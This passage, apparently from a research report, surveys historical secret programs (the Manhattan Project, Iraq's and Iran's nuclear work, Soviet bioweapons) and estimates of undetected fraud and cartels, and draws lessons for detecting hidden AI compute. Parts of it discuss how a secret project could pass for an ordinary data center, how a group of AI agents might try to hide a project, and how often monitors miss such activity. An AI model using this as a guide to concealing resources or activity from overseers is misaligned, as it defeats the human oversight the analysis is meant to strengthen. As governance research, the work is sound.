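Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, thinks the article could have been very useful to a spy. But an ordinary reader would have found the true details mixed with several wrong explanations, and an engine-stopping beam no harder to believe in than an atomic bomb.

### The money and the congressman

At first, officials paid for the project with money that Congress had approved for other purposes. By 1944 they feared that Germany was ahead and wanted $800 million specifically for the bomb. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson, describes how congressional leaders put the money under the heading "expediting production". Only seven or eight members of Congress knew what it was for. Edmondson read the floor debates and found no real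 discussion of the bill's contents.

Albert Engel, a Republican congressman from Michigan, came closer than most to uncovering the project. He visited military sites at his own expense to look for waste, and he became suspicious of Oak Ridge because the Army would not let him in. Robert Patterson (1945), the under secretary of war, recommended showing him rough costs for land, housing and roads, which Patterson thought would satisfy him "for the time being". The costs were real but did not reveal what the plants were for. Engel kept asking and eventually got a tour.

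Harry Truman, then a senator investigating wasteful spending, also asked about the money. The war secretary, Henry Stimson, asked him to trust the Army, and had to explain the project to him after Truman became president in 1945.

### Where the public and the Axis powers stopped

Americans near the sites completed more of the five steps than the project's reputation for secrecy suggests. The former director of a school at Los Alamos said that everyone in Santa Fe knew some sort of scientific project was under way at the site. They could also attribute it to the government, since soldiers guarded the entrance. They did not recognize what the government was accumulating, and many lost interest after a few months without news.

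Some people in Washington knew much more. History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project* reports that Wellerstein calls the Army's work on an atomic weapon something of an "open secret" there. Those who knew did not act, many because they did not want to interfere with an American weapon during a war. The Speaker of the House, Sam Rayburn, later recalled catching a congressman who had just told a reporter about the $800 million. Rayburn told the reporter that a good American would not write about it, and the reporter did not.

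The wider public learned of the bomb on August 6, 1945, nearly three years after construction began at Oak Ridge, and only because the government had used it. By then the project had grown large enough to build atomic weapons.

It seems that either German and Japanese agents never collected the scattered reports, or nobody who read them recognized their importance. Wellerstein finds little sign that either country followed up the Cleveland article, and thinks the project was lucky. A commenter on his post points out that the United States was running dozens of other secret military projects, so a German spy would have had no obvious reason to pick this one.

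Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source* quotes an insider's account that none of the known press leaks attracted particular interest, as far as the project could find out. This is weak evidence, because the project was badly wrong about spies. Its 1944 internal history claimed that prompt action had stopped any substantial loss of information to espionage (Aftergood 2014, *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*).

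### What the Soviet Union knew

Shortly after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, Soviet intelligence reported that Britain and the United States were working on a fission weapon (Högselius and Klüppelberg, *Bomb Geographies*). That was more than a year before construction began at Oak Ridge. The Soviet government therefore learned of the project before the project was using much land, electricity or freight that anyone could notice.

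Later spies supplied technical details. The physicists Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall passed on information about the bomb, and Russell McNutt provided plant designs for Oak Ridge. Spies handed over about 10,000 pages of technical material in all, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*. Two spies separately gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, which reassured Soviet leaders that the design was not a trick. The Soviet Union copied it for its first nuclear test.

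So the first four steps succeeded. The Soviet Union, a US ally, was in no position to stop the project, but it could build its own bomb. It responded slowly at first. Stalin started only a small program in late 1942 or early 1943, and in September 1944 its scientific director was still pleading for more support, according to the Wilson Center's *Pervukhin, Mikhail*.

### Silence in the journals

The physicist Georgy Flerov reached the same conclusion without spies. In 1942, while a lieutenant in the Red Army, he noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a nuclear weapon and wrote to Stalin recommending a Soviet bomb program, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

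Bernstein recounts in *Secrets* that Glenn Seaborg and colleagues, who had discovered plutonium at the University of California, submitted two letters about it to the *Physical Review*, but the details stayed unpublished until after the war.

Flerov had helped discover that uranium can split spontaneously, so he knew which questions other physicists should have been pursuing and could recognize the absence of papers on them as evidence. Most people would not have noticed that anything was missing from the journals.

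Silence can also have innocent causes, since a war takes physicists away from their usual research. Suppose a reader starts with a 10% belief that a secret program exists, and a program would make the papers disappear with a probability of 90%. If the war alone would do so with a probability of only 10%, the gap raises his belief to 50%:

(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5

If the war alone had a 50% chance of stopping the publication of fission research, Flerov's belief in a secret bomb project would rise only to about 17%. These numbers are invented, but they show why his inference needed support from other evidence. Soviet intelligence had that evidence, and the government recalled him from the front in 1943.

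Other attempts at secrecy left similar traces. Engel grew more suspicious because the Army kept turning him away. The censors' request to editors, as quoted by Gizmodo, listed uranium, heavy water and cyclotrons (machines that accelerate atomic particles) among the forbidden subjects, so a foreign agent who obtained a copy would have had a good idea of what to investigate. It also listed elements such as hafnium and ytterbium, which would have made the important subjects harder to pick out. The government could have hidden the gap in the journals by letting physicists keep publishing harmless papers, but this would have taken up their time and might have revealed something secret.

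### Whether it could happen today

The physical side of the project would be much harder to hide now. Commercial satellites would show a new city on 240 square kilometres of cleared land, and tens of thousands of workers would carry phones with cameras. No office now asks American newspapers to avoid writing about whole fields of physics. People in Congress told Edmondson that a member who knew of such a secret today would probably rush to reveal it.

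Edmondson herself is less sure. In her experience, senior members of the defense and intelligence committees tend to keep secrets, and a newspaper might hesitate to print such a story on the word of one source. The government also still hides spending on secret activities in black budgets, a practice the journalist Tim Weiner traces to the "expediting production" item of 1944.

Satellites would also not settle the hardest question, which is what a site is for. Most of Los Alamos's neighbours and Oak Ridge's tens of thousands of workers did not know what those sites were for. The data center boom could now provide cover, as war production did then. Oak Ridge's 269 MW is less than a third of the computing load at OpenAI's Abilene site, so a secret project with the same power demand could look like another large data center. It would also need far fewer workers than Oak Ridge did, so fewer people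 might talk.

A government could probably still hide the purpose of a project this large, but not the site. A company or a group of AI agents would find it harder to hide even the purpose, because it could not ask Congress to disguise its spending or the press to drop a story. The Manhattan Project also relied heavily on its workers' patriotism, which would be hard to reproduce without a war.

Spies could be at least as useful now. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests that people working on AI might pass on secrets for money, out of nationalism or because they believe in sharing research openly, and that penalties for spying are lower in private industry. A lack of publications would be a weaker clue than it was for Flerov, because AI companies already withhold many of their methods from competitors. A rival government would therefore have good reason to rely on informants, who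 could reveal a project before it had any buildings to photograph.

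## Secret weapons programs in Iraq, Iran and the Soviet Union

After 1945, a government that wanted to repeat the Manhattan Project in secret had to hide it from rivals who knew what to look for. From the early 1970s, many governments also had to hide such work from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries without nuclear weapons use their uranium and plutonium only for peaceful purposes. The agency has a written standard for how much missing material matters and how quickly inspectors should notice the loss.

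### The inspectors' standard

The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive ...", allowing for losses during manufacturing. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235. Enrichment raises that share, and uranium counts as highly enriched at 20% or more.

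The deadline for detecting missing nuclear material depends on how quickly a government could turn it into the metal parts of a bomb if everything else were ready.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Deadline for noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from a compound | 1 month |
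| The same materials in used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The IAEA set out these deadlines in a 2001 glossary and accepts longer ones in countries where it has found no sign of secret nuclear work. The one-month deadline looks long, because a well-prepared government could turn stolen metal into bomb parts within ten days, almost three weeks before inspectors were due to notice. The estimates leave out the time it would still need to transport the material and assemble the weapon.

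A significant quantity is also small compared with what a big plant handles. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year from used fuel and measures it to within 1%, the error could be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The plant's records could therefore balance even if someone had taken enough for a bomb, so inspectors also seal containers and install cameras. When they plan their checks of the records, they aim for a 90% chance of detecting a loss in some cases and only 20% in others, and they usually accept false alarms in up to 5% of checks.

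Nevertheless, Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no case in about 50 years of a state trying to take a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under these inspections. States may have feared detection, but they may also have found it easier to build a second set of plants without telling the inspectors.

### Iraq's undeclared sites

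Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons program in the 1980s and came close to building a bomb. It worked on two ways of enriching uranium, calutrons and gas centrifuges. A calutron, the device that the Y-12 plant used at Oak Ridge, sends electrically charged uranium through a strong magnetic field, where the lighter uranium-235 follows a tighter curve and lands in a separate collector. A gas centrifuge spins a uranium gas so fast that the heavier uranium moves towards the wall.

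Calutrons need a lot of electricity. The Y-12 calutron plant's consumption averaged about 104 MW, enough to run 80,000 to 100,000 H100 chips. A smaller plant would need less, and would draw almost no power until it started operating.

On January 16, 1991, just before a US-led coalition began bombing Iraq, the coalition's target list contained two nuclear-related sites. After the war, inspectors found more than 20 sites involved in Iraq's nuclear program, 16 of which they described as main facilities, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The target list therefore included at most an eighth of the main facilities. Intelligence services may have known of somewhat more sites than were listed, because military planners may leave out places that the services suspect but can't confirm.

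Inspectors had been visiting Iraq throughout, but only at the sites it declared. The standard agreement allowed them to ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but in practice governments considered a request appropriate only if the IAEA already had credible evidence of a violation, which was hard to get without visiting the site. The agency did not begin using satellite images until the 1990s.

Baker describes how, after invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq planned to take uranium from a reactor under inspection and make it into a weapon. Iraq dropped this part of its program when coalition bombs unintentionally destroyed equipment it needed to make the weapon. The last of the five steps therefore succeeded without the earlier ones.

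After Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council required it to disclose its weapons programs, which gave inspectors far greater powers. On April 19, 1991, Iraq first declared that it had no forbidden nuclear materials. Eight days later it admitted only to what the IAEA already knew about and to a peaceful research program, the inspector David Kay recalls in the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*.

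Investigators gradually learned more from searches and Iraqi admissions. That September, The New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991) listed parts of the program unknown to outsiders before the war. Inspectors were still looking for foreign-made calutron parts, coil-winding machines for the magnets, and machine tools that Iraq had stripped from buildings. A CIA analysis published by the Military Health System adds that the bombing had missed several warehouses and burial sites used for nuclear material or equipment, and that Iraq moved some of their contents after the war to deceive inspectors.

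Even with these powers, inspectors had not found everything four years later. In 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and a former head of the weapons programs, defected to Jordan. Iraq then handed over more than 500,000 pages of hidden documents, 17 tonnes of special steel and enough carbon fibre for over 1,000 centrifuges, presumably because it expected Kamel to reveal them anyway. Papers and metal in storage are much easier to hide than a working plant, so the late discovery doesn't mean inspectors had missed an active bomb factory.

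### The Additional Protocol

The failure in Iraq led the IAEA to start a reform in 1993, which produced the model Additional Protocol in 1997. A country that adds the protocol to its standard agreement must report on more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, centrifuge workshops, research that uses no nuclear material, and ordinary buildings on the same site as a nuclear plant. Inspectors can visit these places with 24 hours' notice.

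Inspectors can also ask to take samples anywhere else in the country. Enriching uranium tends to leave tiny particles on walls and floors, and a laboratory can use them to tell whether someone has processed uranium there, even after the equipment has gone. If the government says it can't provide access, it must try to satisfy the inspectors in another way, for example at a neighbouring location.

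This makes it easier to confirm a suspicion, but inspectors still have to know where to look. Baker examined the four countries where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be secret nuclear facilities:

| Country | What led inspectors to the sites |
|---|---|
| Iraq | Special powers from the Security Council after the war |
| North Korea | Tips from the United States |
| Iran | Tips from intelligence services |
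| Syria | Tips from Western intelligence services, after Israel had bombed a reactor |

The IAEA's ordinary procedures did not lead it to the sites in any of the four cases. Most of these cases predate the protocol or involve countries without it, so they don't show how well the new rules work. Inspectors did find one important clue when their measurements showed that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it claimed. Diplomacy still failed, and North Korea left the treaty and built nuclear weapons.

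Intelligence services could publish what they know without involving the IAEA, but other governments may distrust a rival's secret evidence. IAEA inspectors can check that evidence in a way that more governments accept. In Syria, for instance, officials said some suspicious material was for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its use as filtering acid.

Baker calls the protocol nearly untested because he knows of no country that has tried to build or run a secret plant for making nuclear fuel while the protocol applied to it. The protocol did help inspectors in Iran, where samples from three suspected sites contained man-made uranium particles that the government struggled to explain. Commercial satellite images also contradicted Iran's claim that nothing had happened at one location during a certain period.

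Countries don't have to adopt the protocol. In 2024, 137 of the 182 countries with the standard agreement also had the protocol in force, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The IAEA concluded for 75 of them that all nuclear material in the country was in peaceful use. For another 61, it could conclude this only about the declared material. The agency often takes years to finish its evaluations, so the narrower conclusion is not in itself a reason to suspect a country.

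Baker is cautiously optimistic that governments could verify rules on AI chips too. He recommends starting with a limited inspection system that governments can expand quickly once they want to. The Iraqi case supports that advice, because inspectors there got the powers they needed only after a war. It gives less reason to be confident that inspectors would find undeclared data centers.

### Natanz and Fordow

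Iran's first large enrichment site, Natanz, became public in 2002. Baker finds it convincing that American intelligence told the IAEA about the site before the Iranian dissident group that many people credit with revealing it. The second site, Fordow, became public in September 2009. Iran wrote to the IAEA about it shortly before Western governments announced it, reportedly because Iran had learned that Western intelligence services had found the plant. Intelligence services therefore probably discovered both sites before they became public.

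Neither plant had begun enriching uranium when it became public, so there was not yet any material to make into a bomb. By the IAEA's standard, outsiders found both in time, which is much better than they did in Iraq.

But finding the plants did not stop Iran from accumulating uranium. The IAEA inspected both, and Iran went on to enrich uranium there far beyond what a power station needs. By June 2025 it had about 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60%, while inspectors were visiting its nuclear sites almost daily. In significant quantities:

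440.9 kg × 60% ≈ 265 kg of uranium-235

265 kg ÷ 25 kg ≈ 10.6 significant quantities

According to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, similarly estimated that the material could be enough for as many as ten bombs. He added that this did not mean Iran had one.

### Uranium that inspectors can no longer find

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants. They also ended inspections there, because the IAEA withdrew its staff for their safety and Iran has not let them back into the bombed sites. A second war began in February 2026.

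In its report of November 13, 2026, the IAEA could not verify where the 440.9 kilograms were or what state they were in. It had also lost track of 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium, as The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports. For highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor, the standard deadline is one month. Seventeen months had passed. The agency had already called the checks "long overdue" in June, according to Financial Express' *Where is Iran’s enriched uranium?*

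The agency also could not confirm that Iran had kept the material in peaceful use. Tabnak, an Iranian news site that published the November report, points out that this doesn't prove Iran has diverted any of it. Grossi said in June that the "widespread impression" was that the uranium was still near Isfahan, where it had been before the attacks. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that in October he saw no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild its damaged plants.

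Iran told the IAEA in 2025 about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, the day the bombing started. They still don't know exactly where it is or whether it contains uranium, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

The 440.9-kilogram uranium stock is small enough to hide almost anywhere. As metal, it would fill about 23 litres, or two large buckets, though Iran keeps it in a bulkier compound. Outsiders could detect its production, which took years and required large plants and thousands of machines, but storing it leaves far fewer traces. An actor who accumulates something compact may therefore be easy to notice for years and then become hard to detect.

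The bombing made Iran's remaining uranium harder to track, but it probably also made it harder for Iran to produce more. Iran now also has an argument for keeping inspectors out, because both attacks followed IAEA findings. Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes.

The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, for the first time in 20 years. The US State Department has offered $20 million and possible relocation for information about Iran's nuclear work, an offer Iran called "appalling".

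### The Soviet biological weapons program

A nuclear program needs uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can count, whereas a biological weapons program can start with a few living cells and grow the rest. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned biological weapons but had no inspectors. It was beginning a massive expansion of its own program at the time, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012).

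The Soviet biological weapons program became by far the largest in history. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that it had five military facilities and a network of nearly 50 institutes and factories that looked civilian. Some worked under the Academy of Sciences or the ministries of health and agriculture, and others under Biopreparat, a supposedly commercial drug organisation. Wright (2001), in *Vladimir Pasechnik*, puts Biopreparat's staff at several thousand scientists and technicians. The highest estimates for the whole program reach 65,000 people, though many would have been support staff.

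Civilian laboratories gave good cover because they needed nearly everything a weapons laboratory does. A vaccine factory grows bacteria in large steel tanks called fermenters, keeps dangerous strains in freezers and filters the air that leaves the building. The Soviet Union also had real outbreaks of plague to study. An outsider who saw orders for fermenters or photographs of a guarded laboratory could not tell from them whether the laboratory made vaccines or weapons.

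The clearest public trace was a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk that killed at least 64 people. The city had a military biological facility, and the United States suspected a leak. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which was plausible because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock and people can catch it from infected animals.

Proof of a leak would not by itself have shown that the facility was making weapons, because the treaty allows countries to keep small amounts of dangerous microbes for vaccines and other protective work. A release large enough to kill dozens of people would have been hard to reconcile with vaccine research, but it would still have exposed only one military site and not the civilian network. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted what had happened only in the 1990s.

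### What Pasechnik revealed

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major Biopreparat institute, asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris during a visit to France. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed that the Soviet biological weapons program was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated.

Western governments had therefore recognised that a program existed and attributed it to the right country, but they had badly misjudged its size. They found the program fairly early, but if detection includes knowing how large it was, the lag was about 17 years from the treaty.

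Pasechnik could describe institutes and research better than plans for using the weapons, because even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearances to learn of the most important military decisions. In 1992 Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, defected to the United States and provided many more details.

The program continued into the 1990s. Biopreparat shrank greatly after the Soviet Union broke up, and more than half of its scientists left. The collapse of the state that paid them probably did more to reduce the program than its discovery did, although foreign governments had to know about the institutes before they could press Russia about them.

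### Electricity, equipment and people

| | Iraq | Iran | Soviet biological program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | High for calutrons | Much lower for centrifuges | Similar to drug and vaccine factories |
| Distinctive equipment | Large magnets, coil winders, centrifuge parts | Thousands of centrifuges | Very little, since vaccine makers use fermenters too |
| People with some knowledge | Staff at more than 20 sites | Staff at a few large plants | Thousands of scientists, few of whom knew the whole program |
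| Main source of discovery | Inspectors with special powers, later a defector | Intelligence services and dissidents | Defectors |

Monitoring electricity use would have been most useful for finding Iraq's calutrons. Centrifuges enrich uranium with a small fraction of the power that calutrons need, so a small centrifuge plant can pass for an ordinary factory in an electricity company's records. An observer would have learned almost nothing about biological weapons programs from their power use.

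Distinctive equipment seems to matter more. Few buyers need calutron magnets or the special steel and carbon fibre for centrifuges, so a supplier who notices such an order has good reason to ask what it is for. Tests can also reveal a weapon. About five years after work began on a Russian missile, the United States accused Russia of secretly developing it in violation of a 1987 treaty. Baker thinks the violation may have been impossible to recognise before the later test flights. Five years after the accusation, Russia had deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles, so the United States probably discovered them before they gave Russia a substantial advantage. Soviet biologists, by contrast, could work for years without a test visible from abroad.

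It might seem that a secret shared by tens of thousands of people could not last. On the highest estimate of its staff, the Soviet program did about a million person-years of work between the treaty and Pasechnik's defection:

65,000 people × 17 years ≈ 1.1 million person-years

If it had only 5,000 staff, the total would be 85,000 person-years, and one senior defector would still be a very low rate. The Manhattan Project had at least three spies in fewer than 400,000 person-years.

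These rates are crude because they count only people whose names became public and give a cleaner the same weight as a director. They still suggest that the number of employees is a poor guide to how long a secret will last. Most Soviet staff could not travel abroad, risked severe punishment and knew little beyond their own laboratory. Pasechnik was an exception because he knew important information and was able to travel to Paris.

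## What the cases share and what undiscovered ones would change

Discovery took less than an hour in one case and 17 years in another. Some rows of the table give the time to public disclosure instead of the detection lag, or alongside it. The last column is a judgment, because several cases failed at more than one step.

| Case | Peak size | Size against the background | Detection lag | What led to discovery | Step that failed |
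|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ajman data center (not hidden) | 100 MW planned | One building site among many | About 5 months | The developer's announcement | Recognition |
| Bitcoin mining in China | About 2,100 MW | 21% of world mining | At most 6 months to the public | Mining-pool records | Attribution to sites |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips | 660,000 H100e | 3% of world computing power | About 10 months to the public (Supermicro) | Trade records and sellers' accounts | Attribution |
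| Charles Parks | $3.5 million of computing | Negligible for two large cloud providers | Under 8 months | Unpaid bills | Recognition |
| OpenAI's agents | About 1,200 agents | Small beside billions of agent runs | 2 weeks; 9 weeks to the public | Activity records and a victim's alarms | Action |
| Danske's Estonian branch | €200 billion over nine years | 40% of the branch's payments | 4 months after purchase; 10 years to the public | A foreign central bank, later a whistleblower | Action |
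| Archegos | $160 billion of bets | Over half of some companies' traded shares | About a year | Missed payments to banks | Recognition |
| Russia's shadow fleet | 940 tankers | 17% of the world's oil tankers | Up to 2 years to the first EU listings | Radio signals and satellite images | Action |
| Binance theft | $6.36 billion | Not known | Under an hour | Public payment records | Action |
| Manhattan Project | 130,000 employees | Oak Ridge used 0.9% of US electricity | None for the Soviet Union; 3 years to the public | Spies | Recognition by Germany and Japan |
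| Iraq's nuclear program | Over 20 sites | Not known | Years | Inspections after a war | Recognition |
| Iran's uranium | 441 kg, highly enriched | Far beyond a power station's needs | None: outsiders found the plants before they ran | Intelligence services | Action |
| Soviet biological weapons | Up to 65,000 people | Mixed in with civilian drug and vaccine work | 17 years to learn its size | A defector | Recognition of its size |

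### How the cases came to light

All 13 cases left traces, and somebody recorded most of them. The failure usually came later, in recognizing what the traces meant (six cases), identifying who was responsible (two) or acting on the information (five).

None of these discoveries began with electricity use, the trace people most often expect to expose a large actor. Malaysia's power company did use its meters to find illegal bitcoin mines, but it was looking for stolen electricity. Physical signals helped most with Russia's tankers, which have to broadcast their position.

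More of the discoveries began with records. Usually somebody had lost money, as with Parks's unpaid bills and the Binance theft, or had compared two records that looked normal separately, as with Megaspeed's imports and its stock of chips. Nobody added up Archegos's bets in time. Having a large share of the background doesn't make an actor easier to notice if no observer can see the whole share.

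Human sources mattered most when the secret was a site's purpose, as with the Manhattan Project's spies and the Soviet defector. They also matter in ordinary business. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied all reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees, the media and industry regulators played a larger part in detecting them than investors, auditors and the SEC did. Access to information and the prospect of a reward each made people more likely to speak up.

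Several of the largest totals belonged to many separate owners, as with Chinese miners, chip smugglers and Danske's customers. Most of the single actors that became very large were governments. Archegos is the main exception, and it lasted about a year at that scale.

### Two ways the list misleads

All 13 accumulations in the table are there because they came to light, so the table would look the same if observers had missed a hundred others. The record of nuclear inspections has the same problem. Baker cites a count of seven countries that pursued nuclear weapons while they belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. None is known to have acquired one before leaving the treaty, but a country that did so secretly would not be in the count.

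Famous cases mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose 100 actors try to grow in secret. Observers stop 80 while they are small, discover another 15 years later, when they are already large, and never find the other 5. Someone who lists all 95 discoveries would conclude that nobody escapes, while someone who lists only the 15 famous ones would conclude that observers are always late. Both would be wrong, because observers caught 80% early and missed 5% completely.

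The table leans towards famous cases. A customs officer who stops one box of chips gets much less attention than a $2.5 billion indictment, and an actor who never tries for fear of being caught gets none. Davies and Ormosi tried to include deterred attempts in their estimates for cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree on prices. On their cautious estimates, deterrence prevents at least twice as much harm as detection removes, and undetected harm is at least twice as large as detected harm. Enforcement can therefore work better than its list of successes suggests while still missing most of the harm that occurs.

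The patterns in the table may also come partly from selection. A secret program is less likely to be in the table if everyone in it kept quiet, so the table probably overstates how often people talk.

The detection lags are harder to judge. Most studies find that discovered cartels lasted five to seven years on average. Some researchers expect undiscovered ones to last longer, because nobody interrupted them, while others expect them to be shorter-lived, because a cartel that collapses within months may never attract attention. Harrington and Wei, in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*, show that the two averages are equal if every cartel faces the same yearly chances of collapse and discovery, because discovery then removes the same fraction of cartels at every age. Differences between real cartels do create a bias, but Harrington and Wei estimate that it is modest.

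Even an unbiased average doesn't reveal how many cartels escape. If 15% of cartels end each year, they last about 6.7 years on average. Perhaps the authorities discover all of those that end. Or perhaps 10% collapse by themselves and the authorities discover 5.6% of the rest, which leaves the same number running:

0.90 × (1 − 0.056) ≈ 0.85

If no cartels collapsed, the authorities would eventually discover all of them. If 10% collapsed each year and stayed secret afterwards, the authorities would discover only about a third. The discovered cartels would have the same average age in both cases. Harrington and Wei note that many studies treat a figure of around 15% as the yearly chance of getting caught, when it is only the upper limit. Similarly, we can't tell from the lags in the table what share of secret accumulations were never discovered.

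### Estimating the number nobody found

Ecologists estimate how many animals they have never seen by catching some, marking and releasing them, and checking how many animals in a second catch have marks. This method, called capture-recapture, also works on lists.

Suppose journalists find 40 secret computing clusters and customs officers, working independently, find 30. Twelve clusters are on both lists. The officers therefore found 12 of the journalists' 40, or 30%. If they found 30% of all clusters, the total is:

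30 ÷ 0.30 = 100

Multiplying the lengths of the two lists and dividing by the number of clusters on both gives the same answer (40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100). The lists contain 58 different clusters, so neither search found the other 42.

*Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* applies this arithmetic to official and church records to estimate how many deaths went unreported. The method requires that a death's presence on one list doesn't affect its chance of being on the other, so the researchers first merged two sets of official records that depended heavily on each other.

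Journalists and customs officers could easily break that rule. The overlap will grow if officers get leads from newspapers, because they will find more of the journalists' clusters, and it will shrink if they avoid cases that reporters are already covering.

| Clusters on both lists | Estimated total | Estimated number nobody found |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 200 | 136 |
| 12 | 100 | 42 |
| 24 | 50 | 4 |

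If the true total is 100 and shared leads raise the overlap to 24, the estimate will be 50, and the searchers will think they have found nearly everything. Even if the searches are independent, chance could easily produce an overlap of 10 or 14, which would change the estimate to 120 or 86.

Searching the same places causes a similar error. If both groups look only in countries with public trade records, the estimate of 100 covers only clusters those searches could have found, and it would be the same however many clusters exist elsewhere.

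The evidence on smuggled chips shows how badly this can go wrong. Epoch AI lists 12 alleged actors in its evidence of diversion and 6 in its evidence of resale, with 5 on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 14, and the lists already contain 13, so only about one smuggler would remain undiscovered, which hardly anyone would believe. The overlap is large because a journalist who finds a smuggler willing to talk learns both where he got the chips and where he sold them. Epoch AI does not use the lists this way.

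*Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* points out that nobody can test directly whether two lists are independent. A third list helps researchers check how the sources depend on each other, and *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three. But three lists can still all miss the same cases. *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and Plettinckx, 2020) instead assumes limits on how strongly the lists depend on each other and calculates a range for the total. For hidden clusters, reporting a wide range would be more honest than reporting a figure of 100.

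In *A tip of the iceberg?*, Ormosi (2011) applied capture-recapture to companies that the European Commission caught in cartels between 1985 and 2005, some of them more than once. The method tracks each company year by year. If the Commission catches a company in one year, misses it the next and catches it again later, the company was presumably still there to be caught in between. These gaps help to estimate how often investigators miss such companies. Ormosi concluded that the authorities discover less than a fifth of all cartels. The version published in 2014 uses data on 588 companies.

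He treats his estimate as an upper limit because the method uses data only from companies that investigators have caught at least once, and the others are probably harder to catch.

### What the collapse of Arthur Andersen exposed

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates undetected fraud without needing two independent lists. Arthur Andersen, one of the five biggest auditing firms, collapsed after the accounting scandal at its client Enron in late 2001. Its other clients had to hire new auditors, and journalists and short sellers had good reason to search those companies' accounts for the next scandal.

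The study assumes that Andersen's clients had committed fraud as often as other companies, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of it. The share of fraud that normally comes to light is then:

rate of fraud found at other companies ÷ rate found at former Andersen clients

If investigators found fraud at 9% of the former clients but only 3% of the others, they would normally detect a third of it.

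The researchers compared 353 former clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. They counted only misconduct that came to light by the end of 2003 and began before December 2001, too early for the new scrutiny to have deterred it. They later repeated most of the comparison for smaller companies.

| Kind of misconduct | Cases at large companies | Share normally detected, large companies | Share normally detected, smaller companies |
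|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud that auditors exposed | 21 | 29% | no data |
| Corrected accounts, except clerical errors | 168 | 34% | 42% |
| Shareholder lawsuits over securities fraud | 63 | 47% | 29% |
| SEC enforcement cases | 59 | 52% | 64% |

Their best estimate is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. The estimate combines the top two rows, because new auditors were most likely to find those kinds of misconduct.

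The assumption that the companies were otherwise alike looks reasonable. Before the collapse, Andersen's clients had shown no more sign of fraud than other companies. The researchers also found no statistically significant difference between the groups from 2004 to 2006, when the extra scrutiny had probably faded.

The assumption that the scrutiny exposed all the fraud is less plausible. If it exposed only 80% of the former clients' fraud, the normal detection rate would be about 26% (0.8 × 33%), so the estimate of a third is an upper limit. An earlier draft of the study, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2014), put the rate at one quarter. The cases are also alleged frauds, because the companies settled before any court ruled on intent.

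Misconduct was not consistently easier to detect at large companies than at smaller ones. It was harder to detect on two measures and easier only on lawsuits, where lawyers prefer defendants with plenty of money. This is only weak evidence against the idea that size exposes an actor, because a large company can commit a small fraud.

A third is a useful reference point for other kinds of secret growth, but their detection rate could easily be higher or lower. A secret cluster may be harder to detect than corporate fraud, because public companies have to publish accounts and pay auditors to check them, and the cluster's owner does neither. It may also be easier to detect, because it needs chips, power and cooling, while a fraud may consist of a few false numbers. Epoch AI relied partly on the fraud estimate when it assumed a detection rate for chip smuggling, so the two figures aren't independent.

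The share of cases that observers find can also differ greatly from the share of resources they find. Suppose there are nine hidden clusters of 1,000 H100e and one of 100,000, and observers find only the largest one. They would have found 10% of the clusters but 92% of the computing power. Undiscovered cases would change the overall picture most if some were large.

### Growth during the delay

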